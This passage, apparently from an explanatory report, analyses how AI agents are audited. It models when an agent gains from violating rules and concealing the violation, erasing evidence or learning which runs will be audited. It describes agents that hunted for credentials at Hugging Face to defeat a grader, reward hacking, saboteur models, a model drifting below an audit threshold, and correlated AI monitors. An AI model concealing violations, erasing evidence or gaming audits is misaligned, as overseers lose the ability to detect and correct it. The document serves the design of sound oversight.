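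A simplified version needs five quantities. Let g be what the agent gains by violating, k the cost of concealing, p the probability of an audit, d the probability that an audit detects the violation, and S the sanction. The agent violates if:

g − k − p × d × S > 0

Suppose a sanction lowers the agent's payoff by 20. An open violation doesn't itself lower the payoff, and an audit detects it 90% of the time. Concealing the violation lowers the payoff by 2 and reduces the chance that an audit detects it to 30%. These invented numbers show how the agent's choice changes when audits become twice as frequent.

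| | Audits of 10% of runs | Audits of 20% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Cheaper choice for a violator | Open | Concealed |
| Gain needed to make a violation worthwhile | More than 1.8 | More than 3.2 |
| Chance of catching each violator | 9% | 6% |

Suppose 100 agents each stand to gain 2.5 from a violation, and another 100 each stand to gain 6. If auditors check 10% of runs, all 200 agents violate openly, and the auditors catch 18 on average. If they check 20%, the agents with less to gain stop violating, while the other 100 conceal their violations, and the auditors catch 6 on average.

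More auditing has halved the violations, but the number caught has fallen by two-thirds. A manager who judged the programme by the number caught would overestimate how much agents had improved. More auditing does not always lower the catch rate, and in this example auditing half of all runs would raise it to 15%. Gans and Holden prove that undeterred violators conceal at least as much when auditing increases, and they derive the condition under which the catch rate falls.

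Concealment can also harm outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for credentials largely to learn how to defeat a check on their work, so the expectation of an audit contributed to the damage.

### Evidence the agent cannot erase

Deterring an agent requires an audit probability of at least (g − k)/(d × S) for every form of concealment that would otherwise benefit it. For an agent that gains 6 and can conceal as above, this means auditing 67% of runs if the sanction is 20, or 6.7% if it is 200. The developer of an agent writes its training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes, whereas a court cannot fine people more than they have.

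This works only if some evidence survives. If the agent can erase every trace by giving up 2, d is zero and the agent keeps a net gain of 4, no matter how frequent the audits or how severe the sanction. A developer then has to make evidence harder to erase or violations less rewarding, for example by giving credit for stopping. If the agent earned 4.5 for honestly admitting that the task is impossible, it would gain only 1.5 more by violating, which is less than the 2 it would give up to erase the evidence.

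A company-run log that agents cannot alter is enough to deter them, but not to settle a customer's dispute with the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it undetected, and ranks company-controlled logs one step above the agent's own account.

Agents must also be unable to find out in advance which runs the company will audit. Suppose the agent that gains 6 can give up 3 to find out, then violate only when no audit is coming. Its expected net gain is 6(1 − p) − 3, which stays positive until the company audits half of all runs. The sanction does not appear in this formula, so increasing it does not help. A company can avoid the problem by choosing which runs to audit after they finish, using an unpredictable random draw.

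Gans and Holden argue that the evidence of the main violation at Hugging Face survived the agents' attempts to alter it. They say the sanction was too small and the grader was drawn too early. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, and stopping earned nothing. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, but that could only take away credit they would not otherwise have earned. Because the grader was fixed in advance, it was also worthwhile to learn how it worked.

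If admitting a past violation brings the full penalty, an agent has a reason to leave it out of its work report. But a much lower penalty for admissions makes the violation more attractive in the first place. Gans and Holden suggest a separate, scalable sanction for continuing after a violation. This works only if continuing without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for the agent.

All these results depend on an agent that understands the audit lottery and responds to it optimally. A trained model may not do either, and a penalty in its objective may not change its preferences. Concealment may also take less of the agent's own resources than is assumed in these results, because the agent would use the company's computers.

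*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about rare, severe audits. It added audits to a model's training and kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones, partly because rare large penalties made the training signal more erratic. In the simplified calculation above, both would work equally well, because only the product of probability and fine matters.

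### Finding the evidence that answers a question

Choosing a run to audit still leaves the reviewer with a long transcript. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study how to find the decisions in a run that a user ought to check, along with the evidence for each. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a task document and asks a model to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document no longer specifies.
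- *SilentSwap* changes what a program does without making its existing tests fail. One example replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning, which alters what an evaluation score measures.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before a user gave feedback. The model has to identify the decision that needs checking without seeing the user's message.

For each FeedbackTrace case, annotators marked the minimal sufficient evidence. For example, to check whether the 13:40 test run supports the claim that all 212 tests pass on the 14:03 code, a reviewer needs the run's stored output and version, the 13:52 edit, and the claim itself. If the records also included forty unrelated file searches, the minimal set would omit them.

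The evidence should also be direct, meaning the test runner's output rather than the agent's description of it. FeedbackTrace keeps each tool call with its result, separate from the paragraphs of the agent's replies, so a reviewer can see which kind of evidence a finding cites.

Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a program that organises a transcript before a model reads it. It groups each user demand with the agent's actions and response, links related groups, and keeps a pointer from every item to its source. The program follows fixed rules, so the same transcript always produces the same graph, and a language model then identifies what matters.

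Across eight models and three measures, the graph improved 22 of the 24 FeedbackTrace scores compared with giving the model the original context, but the best score on any measure was only 0.61. Reviewers should therefore be able to search the full record themselves when a model's selection seems incomplete. The FeedbackTrace targets come from decisions that users commented on, so the benchmark is a weaker test for decisions that users never notice.

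Some questions can't be answered from a short excerpt. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. In one task, none of the 41 agreed cases of reward hacking rested on directly visible evidence in the code. The model judges had to cite evidence from across the run, covering a median of 52% of its steps. To see the pattern, a reviewer might need a list of every experiment, with its score and whether the agent kept the result.

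### Choosing which runs people read

At ten minutes per flag, the 593 flags in the base-rate example would take about 99 hours to review, including more than 82 hours on harmless runs. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses the same problem for regulators. When people have limited time to review an AI system's flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and adding an AI monitor can create a backlog without deterring anyone.

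A second AI reader could reduce the backlog if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, both readers would flag only about 25 of the 9,900. But readers that share training or design may make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms, both would flag about 260. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model judges others from the same company too favourably, which could also lead both readers to miss the same harmful runs.

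People can also find signals that the automated reader misses. In an Anthropic audit exercise, an automated auditor on its own identified only one of three saboteur models. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

A score alone is a poor way to order the queue because it leaves out how much harm an agent's error would do. In the base-rate example, a flag has about a 17% chance of being correct. Suppose a bad run would cost $100 if it affected an internal draft and $50,000 if it affected payment software. The expected loss is then about $17 for a flagged draft run and $8,300 for a flagged payment run.

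An unflagged payment run has about a 0.02% chance of being bad, but its expected loss is about $11, close to that of the flagged draft. A company that reviews only flagged items would never check the payment run. If a claim record links to the merge or release that relied on the claim, software can estimate the consequences and put the payment run near the top of the review queue.

Some reviews should be random, regardless of the score or the consequences. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, targeted audits covered answers with disagreement scores above a threshold. The model showed an early sign of learning to stay just below the threshold, with 3.7% more answers than expected in that range. The effect was small, and the model did not evade targeted audits on a large scale. Random audits have no threshold to avoid, and in this experiment they were as efficient as targeted ones.

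If 1 in 100 runs is bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Such samples are good for estimating how often problems occur but will probably miss a single disastrous run among 10,000. They are also of little use for estimating how many bad runs the AI auditor misses, because only two of its 9,407 unflagged runs are bad. To measure the auditor's detection rate, the company can plant known bad runs among the real ones and count how many the auditor flags.

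### What to show a human reviewer

Suppose a colleague reviews the claim "all 212 tests pass" at 14:15, five minutes after the programmer merged the code. A useful first screen would contain the following:

| Item | What the colleague sees |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | The exact wording, reported at 14:03 about version B, and the 14:10 merge that relied on it |
| Evidence | The stored output of the 13:40 run on version A, and the edit at 13:52 |
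| Evidence not found | No test run after the edit, with the logs and times that the software searched |
| Source of the records | The harness wrote all of them, and no second writer kept a copy |
| Possible next check | Run the tests on version B |

The entry for missing evidence needs to list the logs searched because, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* puts it, "unknown scope is not coverage". If the software searched only the main agent's transcript, it might have missed tests that a subagent ran. The list lets the colleague see this and search the subagent's transcript before concluding that nobody tested the edit.

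Human readers in the Hearsay experiment missed most of the altered records, so software should compare the harness's record with any independent one before the colleague starts reading. It should show discrepancies next to the entries they affect. If an AI auditor has already given a verdict, the colleague could read the evidence before opening the verdict, which would make it easier to notice when the auditor has merely adopted the agent's account.
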